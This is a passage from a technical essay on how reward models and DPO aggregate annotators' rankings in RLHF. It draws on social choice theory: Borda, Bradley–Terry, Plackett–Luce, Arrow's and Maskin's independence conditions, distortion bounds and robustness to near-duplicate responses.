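The first term falls when a highly ranked response gets a higher reward, and the second falls when the responses below it get lower ones. Haldar and colleagues set ρᵢ in proportion to k − i, which is the Borda score for place i, and qᵢⱼ in proportion to j − i, the number of places between the two responses. For five responses, the total weights are:

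| Place | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on raising the reward | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Weight on lowering the reward | 0% | 4% | 13% | 29% | 54% |

Suppose several annotators rank the same responses, and training can give each response any reward. Let U be a response's average raising weight across the annotators and D its average lowering weight. The part of the loss that depends on the response's reward r is U · exp(−r) + D · r, which is smallest at r = log(U/D). The learned reward is therefore the logarithm of a ratio of two positional scores, and the numerator, U, is the Borda count.

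In the running profile of five annotators, the rewards are 0.25 for A, 1.25 for B and −1.43 for C. B leads A by 1.0, about three times its lead under Bradley–Terry, because the lowering weights penalize last places heavily and B has none. The order can also differ from Borda's. In the earlier profile of 11 and 10 annotators, the loss ranks B first, as Plackett–Luce does.

Haldar and colleagues prove that their weights preserve the true order of the responses under certain assumptions, including that each prompt has a single true order. Many other weights, including equal ones, also meet their condition. The proof therefore doesn't determine which weights to use when annotators disagree, much as Young's axioms don't determine the points in a scoring rule.

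The rank weights probably don't explain the higher correlations either. On the smallest model, the researchers tried six versions of the loss with the same weights. Two beat Plackett–Luce DPO, but the other four scored between 0.093 and 0.105, below its 0.113. The mathematical form of the loss seems to have mattered more.

Tang and Feng's Mallows-type loss contains rank weights too. When a ranking covers all five responses, the penalty is 4 units for reversing the top two, 3 for reversing the next two, and 1 for reversing the bottom two. These weights follow from the distance the researchers chose for their model, so a developer who picks that distance also picks the weights.

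### Choosing comparisons on a limited budget

Ranking a few responses produces every pair at once, but nobody can reliably rank a hundred, so with that many a developer has to choose which pairs to show annotators. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) used a simulation to compare methods for making this choice. They gave 100 items hidden values, generated noisy comparisons with ties, and measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the hidden values.

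Their Borda–Copeland method compares all 4,950 pairs once per round and counts wins. It reached a correlation of about 0.96 after one round. With only about 550 randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry did better than counting wins, as expected when items have faced different opponents. Bradley–Terry needed about 20,000 random pairs to match Borda–Copeland.

This is better evidence for comparing every pair than for counting wins. On a complete set of comparisons, a fully fitted Bradley–Terry model would rank the items in the same order as Borda, though the gaps between their scores would differ. The researchers also fitted Bradley–Terry with only 20 small steps of gradient descent, so at the smallest budgets its scores were probably still far from the best-fitting ones.

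Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's own method was the most accurate for most budgets below about 15,000 comparisons. It favors pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict from the results so far, and it needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. However, annotators must work in rounds because each round's pairs depend on earlier answers, whereas a developer can prepare random pairs in advance.

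## Whether annotators' differences are noise or real disagreement

Annotators may choose response A over response B 60% of the time for either of two reasons. A may be slightly better, but each annotator judges quality imperfectly and has only a 60% chance of choosing it. Or 60% of annotators may want what A offers and always choose it, while the other 40% prefer B and always choose that. If each annotator answers only once, both cases produce the same data, so a Bradley–Terry model gives A the same lead of about 0.41 in log-odds.

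If the differences are noise, one response is better for everyone, and the developer can estimate which one more reliably by asking more people. When each annotator independently picks A with probability 60%, the majority of 101 annotators picks A about 98% of the time. If instead 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a larger sample only measures the sizes of the two groups more precisely, and choosing A still gives two people in five a response they like less. Halpern and colleagues argue that reward modeling then goes beyond estimation and becomes preference aggregation, because a single score per response settles a conflict between people. Statistics alone can't determine how to settle it. A developer might side with the majority, look for a response that both groups accept, or weigh how much each group cares.

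Asking the same annotators again, once they have forgotten their first answers, would help distinguish noise from real disagreement. An annotator's two answers would always match if a 60–40 split came from two groups with stable preferences, but would match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) if it were pure noise. Preference data rarely include such repeats, so researchers have mostly looked for other evidence.

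### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses, mostly to real users' requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, but did not count pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better than the other.

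They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a disagreement can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
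| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators come from individual preferences, and that factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt influence more than 75% of them. For example, annotators disagreed about two answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. Errors are the category of disagreement that best fits the noise explanation, since an annotator can miss a mistake.

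This is good evidence that annotators had reasons to differ, but weaker evidence that their preferences are stable. Someone who prefers a short answer today might prefer a long one tomorrow. The researchers also assigned the causes themselves and agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets and measured the gap between the two responses' rewards in each held-out pair. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted annotators' combined scores gave an average gap of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called it a tie. When annotators had strong preferences in both directions, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than the gap for a tie. A policy trained on such rewards would learn to favor one response almost as strongly as if annotators had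 agreed. Language models acting as judges were no better at recognizing disagreement. On MultiPref, one picked a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73% of pairs with high agreement.

### Hidden context and distributions of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues had already treated both noise and disagreement as hidden context, meaning influences on a choice that are missing from the reward model's inputs. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an aid program for low-income students. Training on user feedback therefore teaches the chatbot to leave this information out, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the few who need the grant.

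The researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful response in one half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other. When a developer pools the halves, the criterion behind each label becomes hidden context. They trained reward models on each half and on the pooled data, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary comparisons in which it preferred the response that raters had found more helpful.

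| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, pooled labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, pooled | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, pooled, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, pooled | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, pooled, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

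The last four rows use distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores. In the mean-and-variance version, response A's score follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A and variance σ²_A, and

P(A≻B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ²_A + σ²_B)).

The categorical version instead assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. The cautious versions rank responses by the 1st percentile of their score distributions, which penalizes a response that scores well by one criterion and badly by the other. Ranking this way accounts for the improvement, since ranking by average scores gave higher jailbreak rates than the standard model.

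The distributions also showed that the pooled data was missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the pooled labels.

The experiment dates from 2023 and scored fixed pairs of answers without training a chatbot, so its jailbreak rates are weak evidence about current systems. Its main contribution to later work was the idea of learning a distribution. Zhang and colleagues later changed the training method to use ties and the strength of each preference, and to allow an annotator's scores for similar responses to be correlated. They measured how well each method detected diverging pairs by the chance that it rated a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random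 pair with high agreement, which is 0.5 for guessing. On MultiPref, Bradley–Terry rewards scored 0.46 or less, the 2023 method 0.55 and the revised method 0.62, which is better than chance but still poor. The revised method also predicted individual preferences with 66% accuracy, against 53% for the 2023 method.

Other researchers have moved away from a single reward model. Halpern and colleagues describe work that either groups annotators and trains a reward model for each group, or fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed pairwise shares. Other methods infer an individual user's preferences from a few choices.

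### Why pairwise shares do not reveal average utility

A developer who accepts that people really disagree might aim for the response with the highest average utility (how much a person values a response). Knowing what share of people prefer one response to another isn't enough to find it. Suppose each person values every response on a scale from 0 to 1 and always chooses the one they value more. In both populations below, 60% of people choose response A.

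| Population | The 60% value A and B at | The 40% value A and B at | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 and 0.9 | 0 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Two | 1 and 0 | 0.9 and 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

No rule that uses only the shares can choose B in population one and A in population two. Adding annotators wouldn't help, because the share would stay at 60% in both populations.

If people sometimes choose the response they value less, and do so more often when they barely care, their choices contain some information about how strongly they prefer one response. Suppose each annotator follows a personal Bradley–Terry model and chooses A over B with probability σ(η · [u(A) − u(B)]), where u is that person's utility and η sets how sharply choices follow it. Suppose also that η is 5, one person in five values A at 1 and B at 0, and the others value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The minority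 choose A 99% of the time and the majority choose B 62% of the time, so A's overall share is almost exactly 50%, even though its average utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but their choices are only about four times as far from an even split. Swapping the labels A and B gives another population with nearly the same share and the averages reversed.

The problem arises because σ is curved. If the probability of choosing A rose linearly with the difference in utility, the share of annotators choosing A would reveal the average difference exactly. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people always choose what they value more, no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended this to any preference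 model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with utility. The problem does not arise if annotators' differences are noise, meaning independent errors with the same distribution for every response, because the order inferred from comparisons then matches the order of average utilities.

When people rank all the responses, a response's Borda score depends only on its average position, so it ignores how strongly people feel. This harms the students who need a Pell Grant, but it also prevents a few people with extreme preferences from determining the result. Averaging utilities also requires one person's utility of 0.9 to mean the same as another's, which choices alone don't establish.

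### DPO with several types of user

Shirali and colleagues argue that when users belong to types with different rewards, a developer training a single policy should maximize the average reward across users. Users' choices reveal each type's rewards only up to a constant, so adding a constant to one type's rewards shouldn't change the combined order. Under weak technical conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards meet this requirement, which rules out maximizing the reward of the worst-off type or the product of everyone's rewards. Giving all users equal weight then seems the natural choice.

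DPO doesn't maximize this average, because it fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices and so follows the Borda order. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types rate summaries of different lengths:

| Length | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

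DPO ranks medium summaries highest, although they have the lowest average reward. They win only 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so the fitted rewards differ by about 0.01. At moderate values of β, DPO would treat the three lengths almost equally. Its larger error is that it fails to reflect the higher average rewards of short and long summaries.

Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. For 306 questions, changing how often each option appears in comparisons could change the Borda order, and for 136 it could change the winner. Survey answers describe the respondents themselves, so they are an imperfect substitute for preferences over an AI system's responses.

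A modest amount of information about annotators allows a correction. Let Δ be the average difference in reward between two responses and V the variance of that difference across people. The share who prefer the first response is approximately

σ(Δ) + ½ · σ″(Δ) · V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. When Δ is positive, σ″ is negative, so disagreement pulls the share toward one half and DPO underestimates the lead.

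To estimate V, a developer needs two answers from the same person. The variance in people's choice probabilities is the chance that someone would choose A twice, minus the square of the chance of choosing it once. For the 60–40 split, this is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0 if the differences are noise and 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24 if there are two stable groups. Dividing this variance by the square of σ's slope at Δ converts it to a variance in rewards. Annotators needn't compare the same two responses twice, because a model trained on each person's answers to two different questions can predict the joint answers. In a small simulation where DPO favored the wrong responses, the correction made the policy favor those with the highest average reward.

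Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator, a class that includes most practical training methods, can consistently estimate V from anonymous data. The variance that a distributional reward model learns from single anonymous choices therefore depends on the model's assumptions, such as that scores are normally distributed.

With an answer from every type on every pair, a developer can recover the best policy exactly by using only the pairs on which all types agree. If Δ_u is type u's reward for A minus its reward for B, the odds that all types choose A, given that they all agree, are

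Π σ(Δ_u) / Π σ(−Δ_u) = exp(Σ Δ_u),

which depends only on the sum of the differences, and hence on their average. The method wastes most of the data. If ten types each choose between two responses at random, they all agree about once in 500 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every consistent loss of the kind they study must discard the disagreements.

They tested this loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained policy's implied rewards gave the same order as the types' average rewards in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. They resampled the simulated answers for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the data that would otherwise be discarded. A more practical method is to train a reward model for each type, average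 the rewards, relabel the data using the averages and run DPO, although this requires knowing the types and storing several models.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how much can be lost when exact recovery is impossible. A rule's distortion is the highest average utility any response could achieve divided by the average utility the rule achieves, for the worst-case population. A rule with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half the highest possible average utility. The analysis assumes utilities between 0 and 1, annotators who each follow a personal Bradley–Terry model with sharpness η, and unlimited data.

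With one comparison per annotator, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

k = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many responses. This is about η/2 when η is large. The proof generalizes the example with a share near 50%. A small minority values one response at 1, and everyone else values all the others slightly. The sizes of the groups make every pairwise share exactly 50%, so a rule can only guess which response the minority needs.

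The number k is σ's slope at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and η. A weak preference can therefore affect the pairwise share up to k times as much per unit of utility as a strong one. If a response wins at least half of its comparisons with the best response, its average utility is at least 1/k of the best response's. Maximal lotteries, which choose responses at random with probabilities based on pairwise margins, meet this bound in every population.

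The Borda winner can lose to the best response head to head, so Gölz and colleagues compare the two through their results against all the responses. This comparison applies the factor k twice, giving an upper bound of k² on Borda's distortion, which grows with the square of η. They also show that for large η, Borda's distortion is at least about η, twice the best possible. The same bounds apply to Bradley–Terry rewards when training can move freely to the top-scoring response.

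| Sharpness η | Chance of choosing the better response when utilities differ by 0.1 | Chance when they differ by 1 | Best possible distortion, k | Upper limit for Borda, k² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as annotators become more consistent, because an annotator who always chooses the better response reveals nothing about how much better it is. In the older theory, where voters make no errors, Borda's distortion is infinite.

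The penalty for drifting from the starting policy can make RLHF perform much worse. Suppose most comparisons include response C, so the fit orders A and B mainly by how often each beats C. A tiny minority who value only B can then put B ahead of A, even though most people get some value from A and none from B. If the starting policy almost never produces C, the penalty keeps C rare, and training mostly moves probability from A to B. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss in such cases can grow exponentially with η.

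This example depends on comparison data that differ greatly from the starting policy's own output. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that Haghtalab also co-authored, focuses on this mismatch in RLHF with a cap on rewards. Its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential result is therefore best read as a warning about where comparison data come from.

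Ordinary populations may also lose far less than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees and used held-out ratings to measure the loss. Nash learning, a training method based on maximal lotteries, had an average distortion of 1.28 in the group it served worst. When the policy could depend on which groups a user belonged to, this fell to 1.08. Their method extends the best possible guarantee to every group at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly all of a group's members share a favorite response that the policy can give, the group's distortion approaches 1. Giving groups different responses avoids part of the conflict, but only when the developer knows something relevant about the user and has no reason to give everyone the same answer.

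### What more answers per annotator can recover

The impossibility of learning average utility can be avoided by assuming much more about people. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove that, under such assumptions, one comparison per annotator is enough to find a response with nearly the highest average utility. They represent each response as a list of numerical features and each annotator as a list of weights that determines their utility for every response to every prompt. They assume that all the weight vectors have the same magnitude, so nobody cares more than anyone else overall. The developer must also be able to produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features. Populations like the one in the Pell Grant example, where a few people care far more than the rest, may violate the equal-magnitude assumption.

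Even then, single comparisons don't reveal how far people's utilities spread around the average. Every comparison splits evenly if half of the annotators have weights opposite to those of the other half, but also if weights point in all directions equally. The spread matters to a developer who dislikes inequality. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but such a developer would choose the first.

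Two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the full distribution of weights under the assumptions of Ge and colleagues. In the population with two opposed camps, an annotator's answer to one question helps predict their answer to a related one, and how well it does so depends on how the weights are distributed. A single graded comparison, in which annotators indicate whether their preference is strong, is also enough.

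Another option is to ask annotators to pick the best of three responses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons can't identify correlations between people's preferences for different responses, while best-of-three choices can. Suppose a quarter of annotators submit each of the rankings A≻B≻C, B≻A≻C, C≻A≻B and C≻B≻A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But half of these annotators would pick C as the best of three, compared with a third if all six were equally common. The difference shows that people who like A also tend to like B.

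Collecting more answers from each annotator helps only if the aggregation rule uses the links between that annotator's answers. Gölz and colleagues prove that even with several comparisons per annotator, the lower bound k still applies to every rule that gives a Condorcet loser no more than an equal share of the probability. These rules include Borda and maximal lotteries, which use only the pairwise totals. InstructGPT's rankings linked each annotator's comparisons, but the rankings were split into pairs to train a single reward model, which did not use those links.

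## How irrelevant responses and near-duplicates change the result

In the running profile, including response C changes whether A or B gets the higher reward, even though all five annotators rank C below B. If the developer leaves C out, A comes first because three of the five annotators prefer it to B. Borda, Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce all put B first if the developer includes C.

| Method | Without C | With C |
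|---|---|---|
| Borda points | A 3, B 2 | A 6, B 7 |
| Bradley–Terry scores | A ahead by 0.41 | B ahead by 0.31 |
| Plackett–Luce strengths | A 0.60, B 0.40 | A 0.32, B 0.53 |

No annotator changed their relative ranking of A and B. C adds five wins to B's total but only three to A's, because the two annotators who rank A below B also rank it below C.

The same rankings could arise if C were a slightly worse paraphrase of B instead of a vague answer. Suppose the developer copies B and makes one sentence clumsy. All five annotators notice, and each ranks the copy directly below the original. Adding the inferior copy has then moved B ahead of A. If A beats the copy 3–2, B overtakes A under Borda only when more than 80% of annotators prefer B to the copy. With an exact copy, and ties counted as half wins, A would stay ahead with a win rate of 60% to B's 45%.

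### Two conditions with the same name

"Independence of irrelevant alternatives" is the name of two different conditions. Arrow's condition concerns the rule that combines people's rankings: the collective order of A and B may depend only on how each person orders A and B. The other condition comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce and concerns the probabilities of people's choices: the odds of choosing A over B must stay the same whatever else is on offer. If S and T are two sets of responses that both contain A and B, Luce's condition requires

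P(A | S) / P(B | S) = P(A | T) / P(B | T),

where P(A | S) is the probability of choosing A from S.

Every Plackett–Luce model satisfies Luce's condition. With strengths of 0.32 for A and 0.53 for B, the odds of A over B are about 0.6 to 1, whether or not C is available. But those strengths come from rankings that include C. Fitting only the same annotators' preferences between A and B gives odds of 1.5 to 1. Including C in the rankings therefore reverses the order of A and B, so the fitting procedure violates Arrow's condition.

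Arrow's condition compares two profiles of the same responses, so it doesn't directly cover removing one. Maskin connects the two cases by treating an absent candidate as one whom everybody ranks last. If the two dissenters ranked B≻A≻C, A would lead B under both Borda and Bradley–Terry, just as if C were absent. When the dissenters move C back above A, B takes the lead, although nobody has changed their order of A and B.

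### Arrow's theorem and Maskin's reply

Arrow's impossibility theorem, first published in 1950, states that with three or more responses, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a collective ranking for every possible profile.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one response to another, so does the collective ranking.
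- Non-dictatorship: no single person's preferences always prevail.
- Independence: the rule satisfies Arrow's condition.

Majority voting on each pair satisfies Arrow's independence condition, because the result between A and B depends only on how people rank those two responses. It violates unrestricted domain, because some sets of rankings produce a majority cycle, which is not a ranking. Borda always produces a ranking but violates independence. A developer who wants one reward per response must violate at least one of Arrow's axioms, and independence is usually the one relaxed because the other three are hard to give up.

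According to Maskin, the main reason to want independence is to prevent spoilers. In an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump≻Kasich≻Rubio, 35% rank Kasich≻Trump≻Rubio and 25% rank Rubio≻Kasich≻Trump. Plurality elects Trump, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. This happens because Rubio takes first-place votes that would otherwise go to Kasich. If Rubio's supporters ranked him last, Kasich would win.

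Maskin's modified condition, which lets a rule also consider how many other candidates each voter ranks between two candidates, still rules out this kind of spoiler. Rubio's supporters place Kasich directly above Trump whether Rubio is first or last, so moving Rubio must not change the order of the other two. In the running profile, however, the dissenters rank C between B and A. Moving C to the bottom changes the number of responses between B and A, so the modified condition allows their order to change. Maskin defends this with an example of the same form as the running profile, but with a 55–45 split instead of 60–40.

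Together with a few other axioms, the modified condition determines the order of A and B here. Suppose annotators can submit only A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A or C≻A≻B. If a third of them submit each, a rule that treats all people and all responses alike must declare a tie. Two of these rankings put A directly above B, and the other puts A two places below B. Under the modified condition, only the sizes of these two groups matter, so A and B tie whenever exactly two-thirds of annotators put A directly above B. Positive responsiveness requires that moving A up against B never hurts A and always breaks a tie in A's favor. A therefore ranks above B if the share is larger than two-thirds, and below B if it is smaller. In the running profile the share is 60%, so every rule that satisfies these axioms ranks B above A.

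Maskin needs two more axioms to prove that Borda is the only rule left for all possible profiles of a very large population. Continuity requires the collective order to pass through a tie before it reverses. Ranking consistency requires that if several separate groups each produce the same strict ranking, the top response in that ranking also comes first when the groups are pooled. Ranking consistency is much weaker than reinforcement, and nearly all the rules that theorists study satisfy it.

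The theorem does need an axiom of this kind when there are three candidates. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs other rules that satisfy the modified condition, unanimity and positive responsiveness while treating all voters and candidates alike. One of these, which Maskin quotes, splits the Borda margin into two parts and multiplies each by a weight between 5 and 7, so it can differ from Borda only when the scores are close. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that with four or more candidates and finitely many voters, Borda is the only rule that satisfies the modified condition and unanimity and treats everyone alike. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, also extend Maskin's result to finite groups, using an axiom that limits how much a small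 change in preferences can affect the outcome.

These results support Borda only if you accept Maskin's way of weakening Arrow's condition. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) combines a different weakening with five other axioms to derive a method based on majority margins. Under that method, A defeats B in the running profile.

### Whether places in a ranking measure strength of feeling

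Maskin counts the responses ranked between two others because they carry information about how strongly a person prefers one of the two to the other. Suppose an observer knows nothing in advance that distinguishes three responses, so that any values a person might assign to them are equally likely in every order. On average, the person's first and third choices are further apart in value than two neighboring choices. For example, if the three values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average gap is 0.5 between first and third and 0.25 between neighbors.

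The argument doesn't show whether the gap between first and second is larger than the gap between second and third. It also doesn't show that one annotator's two-place preference should cancel two other annotators' one-place preferences. Maskin points out that none of the axioms mentions comparisons between people, and that this comparison between annotators follows from all of them together.

If a developer samples responses independently from one model, they meet Maskin's assumption before anyone reads them, because nothing distinguishes one draw from another. On average over many prompts, a response ranked between two others is therefore evidence of a larger gap between them. The assumption fails once the developer reads the responses and sees that two of them say the same thing.

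In the running profile, Borda gives B the same lead whether C is a vague answer or a paraphrase of B, but the two cases support different conclusions about the two dissenters. If C is a vague answer, they have shown that they would rather read generalities than a one-sided argument, which is a reason to think they strongly dislike A. If C is a paraphrase of B, anyone who prefers B to A by more than a trivial amount would also prefer C to A, so C's position is almost no evidence of how strongly they feel.

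Sampling can make the error much larger. Suppose an annotator ranks nine versions of a balanced answer, with values of 0.80, 0.81 and so on up to 0.88, above a one-sided answer with a value of 0.50. The best and worst balanced versions are eight places apart but differ in value by only 0.08, while the worst balanced version and the one-sided answer are one place apart but differ by 0.30. The gap in rank between two responses depends on how many of the model's samples fall between them. It indicates how strongly the annotator prefers one response to another only if the samples are spread fairly evenly over the range of values, which won't happen if the model mostly writes variations on one answer.

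### How Luce's condition can reward the less popular answer

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *RLHF and IIA* that near-duplicates also distort the results when annotators pick a favorite from three or more responses. Their simplest example is a system that guesses people's favorite pet. Half of people choose "dog" and half choose "cat". If the system also offers "feline", dog lovers still choose "dog", but cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline", so the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%. The odds of "dog" over "cat" have doubled, which violates Luce's condition. A model that gives all three words equal rewards predicts that each gets a third of the choices.

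The same thing can happen with answers about basic income. Suppose 60% of people want an answer that takes a stance and 40% want a balanced one. The developer shows them answer A, which takes a stance, a paraphrase of it, A′, and the balanced answer B. People who want a stance choose between A and A′ at random, so A and A′ each get 30% of the choices and B gets 40%. A reward model that satisfies Luce's condition can match these shares only by giving B the highest reward.

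What annotators report, and how the developer uses it, determines whether the mistake occurs:

| Feedback | How the developer fits rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between A and B | Bradley–Terry | A ahead of B by 0.41 |
| Favorite of A, A′ and B | Choice among all three | B ahead of A by 0.29 |
| Favorite of A, A′ and B | Pairs of the favorite against each other response | B ahead of A by 0.29 |
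| Full ranking of A, A′ and B | All pairs, Bradley–Terry | A ahead of B by 0.41 |
| Full ranking of A, A′ and B | Plackett–Luce | A ahead of B by 0.69 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairwise choices might make the results more robust. That doesn't help in this example if the developer knows only each person's favorite, because a person who picks A′ gives no information about how A compares with B. Full rankings supply the missing comparisons. Plackett–Luce then gets the order right but exaggerates A's lead, since a gap of 0.69 implies that 67% of people prefer A to B.

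Xu and colleagues prove that the mistake can occur with any number of responses above two. They assume two kinds of response and two kinds of people, each of whom likes only one kind of response and is indifferent among responses of that kind. Let ζ be the share of the model's responses that are of the more popular kind, and k the number of responses in each query. With unlimited data, the less popular kind gets the higher reward if the share of people who prefer the popular kind is below

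F(ζ) = (ζ − ζᵏ) / (1 − ζᵏ − (1 − ζ)ᵏ).

F is the average share of popular responses in queries that contain both kinds. If the two kinds had equal rewards, the popular kind would win this share of the choices, so the fit gives it a lower reward when it wins less often. With two responses per query, F is always one half, and the kind the majority prefers gets the higher reward. With four responses per query and a model that writes the popular kind 80% of the time, F is 66%, so a 60% preference for the popular kind is too small to give it the higher reward. Starting with a model that already favors the popular answer therefore makes this mistake more likely.

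They also trained a reward model on answers to one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-4 simulated the annotators. In a random 70% of cases, its instructions favored informative answers, which usually came from GPT-4, and in the rest they favored concise answers, which usually came from GPT-3.5. When each query contained one answer from each model, the reward model almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher, which matched the simulated annotators' choices in about 70% of test cases. When each query contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the reward model tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher and matched fewer than 50% of the choices. This happened because the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, getting about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%.

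The experiment demonstrates the mistake clearly, but it used one prompt, simulated annotators and a deliberate three-to-one imbalance, so it doesn't show how often the mistake occurs with ordinary data. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't apply to standard reward modeling or DPO on pairs. The risk is greater when people choose from a longer list, such as when a customer service agent picks one of several replies suggested by a model.

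Some other training methods fail even on pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to reproduce the diversity of people's preferences, treats the logarithm of a response's probability as its reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that the model can express in 10 ways, and 40% prefer an idea that it can express in 100 ways. The method makes each version of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each version of the other, but the popular idea appears only 13% of the time because it has fewer versions. Xu and colleagues expect this to favor long answers, because a long answer has more near-equivalent versions than a short one.

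### Sampling the responses that people compare

Halpern and colleagues explain that near-duplicates are common because a language model's answers to one prompt tend to cluster around a few main ideas and styles, with many variants that differ only in wording, order or length. The number of variants in a sample therefore reflects the model and any filtering more than what people want.

The result of Bradley–Terry training on pairs depends on how often each response is sampled, because a Borda score is an average over sampled opponents. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user. One type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value, 5, compared with 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. When the third response makes up 2% of the sample and the other two are equally common,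 DPO ranks the second response above the first. Raising the third response's share to 4% reverses that order. More annotators would not prevent this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

In this example, the first two responses each win about half of their direct comparisons, so the reversal changes their rewards only slightly. Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal with a larger change in the sample, using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. When all answers were equally common as opponents, the Borda order put "not too likely" first, although it was each political group's second or third preference. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability to other answers changed which answer came first.

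### Robustness to near-duplicates

In voting theory, two candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. A rule is independent of clones if adding a clone never changes whether the winner comes from inside or outside the group of clones. B and C are clones in the running profile, and adding C changes the Borda winner from A to B, so Borda is not independent of clones.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt this idea to reward models, where the sizes of the rewards matter as well as the winner. They measure how similar two responses are by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the texts. Let r be the rewards that a method learns from a set of responses, and r′ the rewards it learns after the developer adds a new response y′. The method is robust to near-duplicates if for every tolerance δ > 0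 there is a distance ε > 0 such that, whenever y′ lies within ε of an existing response y,

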